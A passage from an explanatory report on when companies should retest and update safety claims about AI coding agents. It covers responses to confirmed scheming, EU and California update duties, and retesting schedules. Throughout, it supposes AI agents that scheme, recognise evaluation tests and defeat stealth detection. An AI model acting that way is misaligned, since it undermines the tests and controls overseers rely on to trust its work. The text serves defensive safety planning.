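The response should depend on the type of evidence. In Zhao's chatbot example, a factual error rate above 3% triggers an alert, and a rate above 4% automatically restores the previous version. Such thresholds suit errors that the company tolerates at a low rate, but a single confirmed case of scheming refutes a claim that the model cannot scheme. Restoring an earlier version may leave the assistant's notes in place, so the older version could read what the newer one learned.

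RobotCorp's draft has a stricter response. If the company confirms that the agent has schemed, it suspends the agent and removes from every build all the code the agent has contributed since the last verified version. It also audits shipped products that contain the agent's work. Barrett and colleagues want RobotCorp to rehearse this with a real alarm and record how long the suspension takes, whether the company finds all the code, and how often false alarms occur.

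Evidence from outside the company can also be a reason to reopen the case. Another developer might find a scaffold that greatly improves the same model's planning, or researchers might show that models recognise one of the tests. The external reviewers warn that evaluations remain useful for only a limited time, because a sufficiently stealthy model will defeat the tests meant to detect stealth. The claim should therefore have an expiry date even if the company has noticed no changes, because it may have missed them.

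### Legal duties to update

In the European Union, the main guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a model report that justifies why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The code's examples include material changes to what a model can do, such as through further training or access to more tools, and to how it is used or built into other systems. Signatories must also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

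A new tool can therefore require an update. The code does not list new data sources in the same way, but connecting a model to a company's internal documents could count as a material change in how it is built into other systems. Adding one wiki page almost certainly would not, because the code concerns society-wide risks. The duty to update falls on the model's provider, who may never learn that a customer has added a tool or document.

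California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses more on the model itself. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law has large developers explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A new tool or retrieval source leaves the model unchanged, so it probably would not count unless the developer's framework treats it as a modification. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Preparing the summary could prompt a developer to re-examine an internal coding assistant, but the law does not require the developer to repeat awareness tests whenever the assistant's context changes.

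A company could therefore follow either set of rules and still have an out-of-date awareness claim, so it has to include the stricter triggers in its own scope statement.

### How often to retest

Retesting the 16 wiki configurations for every weekly copy would take 2,144 runs a week, or about 111,000 a year. Retesting them once a quarter would take fewer than 9,000 a year. But if a revealing page gets past the search at a random time, the company would not test with it for an average of six and a half weeks, compared with three and a half days under weekly testing. Testing the 24 configurations with memory over sequences of 21 sessions would take even more runs, about 67,500 sessions each time.

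A less demanding approach is to give the assistant only the passages that changed since the last copy, in a short context, and test it on those each week. This would probably catch a page that is revealing by itself. The company could then run the full tests every quarter to look for revealing combinations of old and new information. Whether that is often enough depends on the company's other protections. A few weeks with an out-of-date claim may be tolerable if reviewers check every change carefully, but not if the claim is the main reason for letting the assistant work unsupervised.

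Frequent testing can also make the tests easier for models to recognise, because test tasks and transcripts may end up in the repository, the wiki or the next model's training data. The company then has to keep writing new tasks, which may cost more than running them.

The company also has to avoid classifying too many changes as needing only a record. An engineer who wants a new tool quickly has a reason to describe it as minor or to split it into several small changes. The external reviewers warn that commercial pressure can override safety judgements unless someone has the authority to veto a decision. Someone who does not benefit from the change should therefore classify it.

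These costs are small for the invoice sorter, which the company would mostly have to retest only when the model, prompt or output format changes. The coding assistant would need constant retesting, because the wiki and repository change every day. The company might do better to spend the money on reviewing the assistant's changes, because a control argument that already assumes the assistant has read the whole wiki still holds when someone adds a page.
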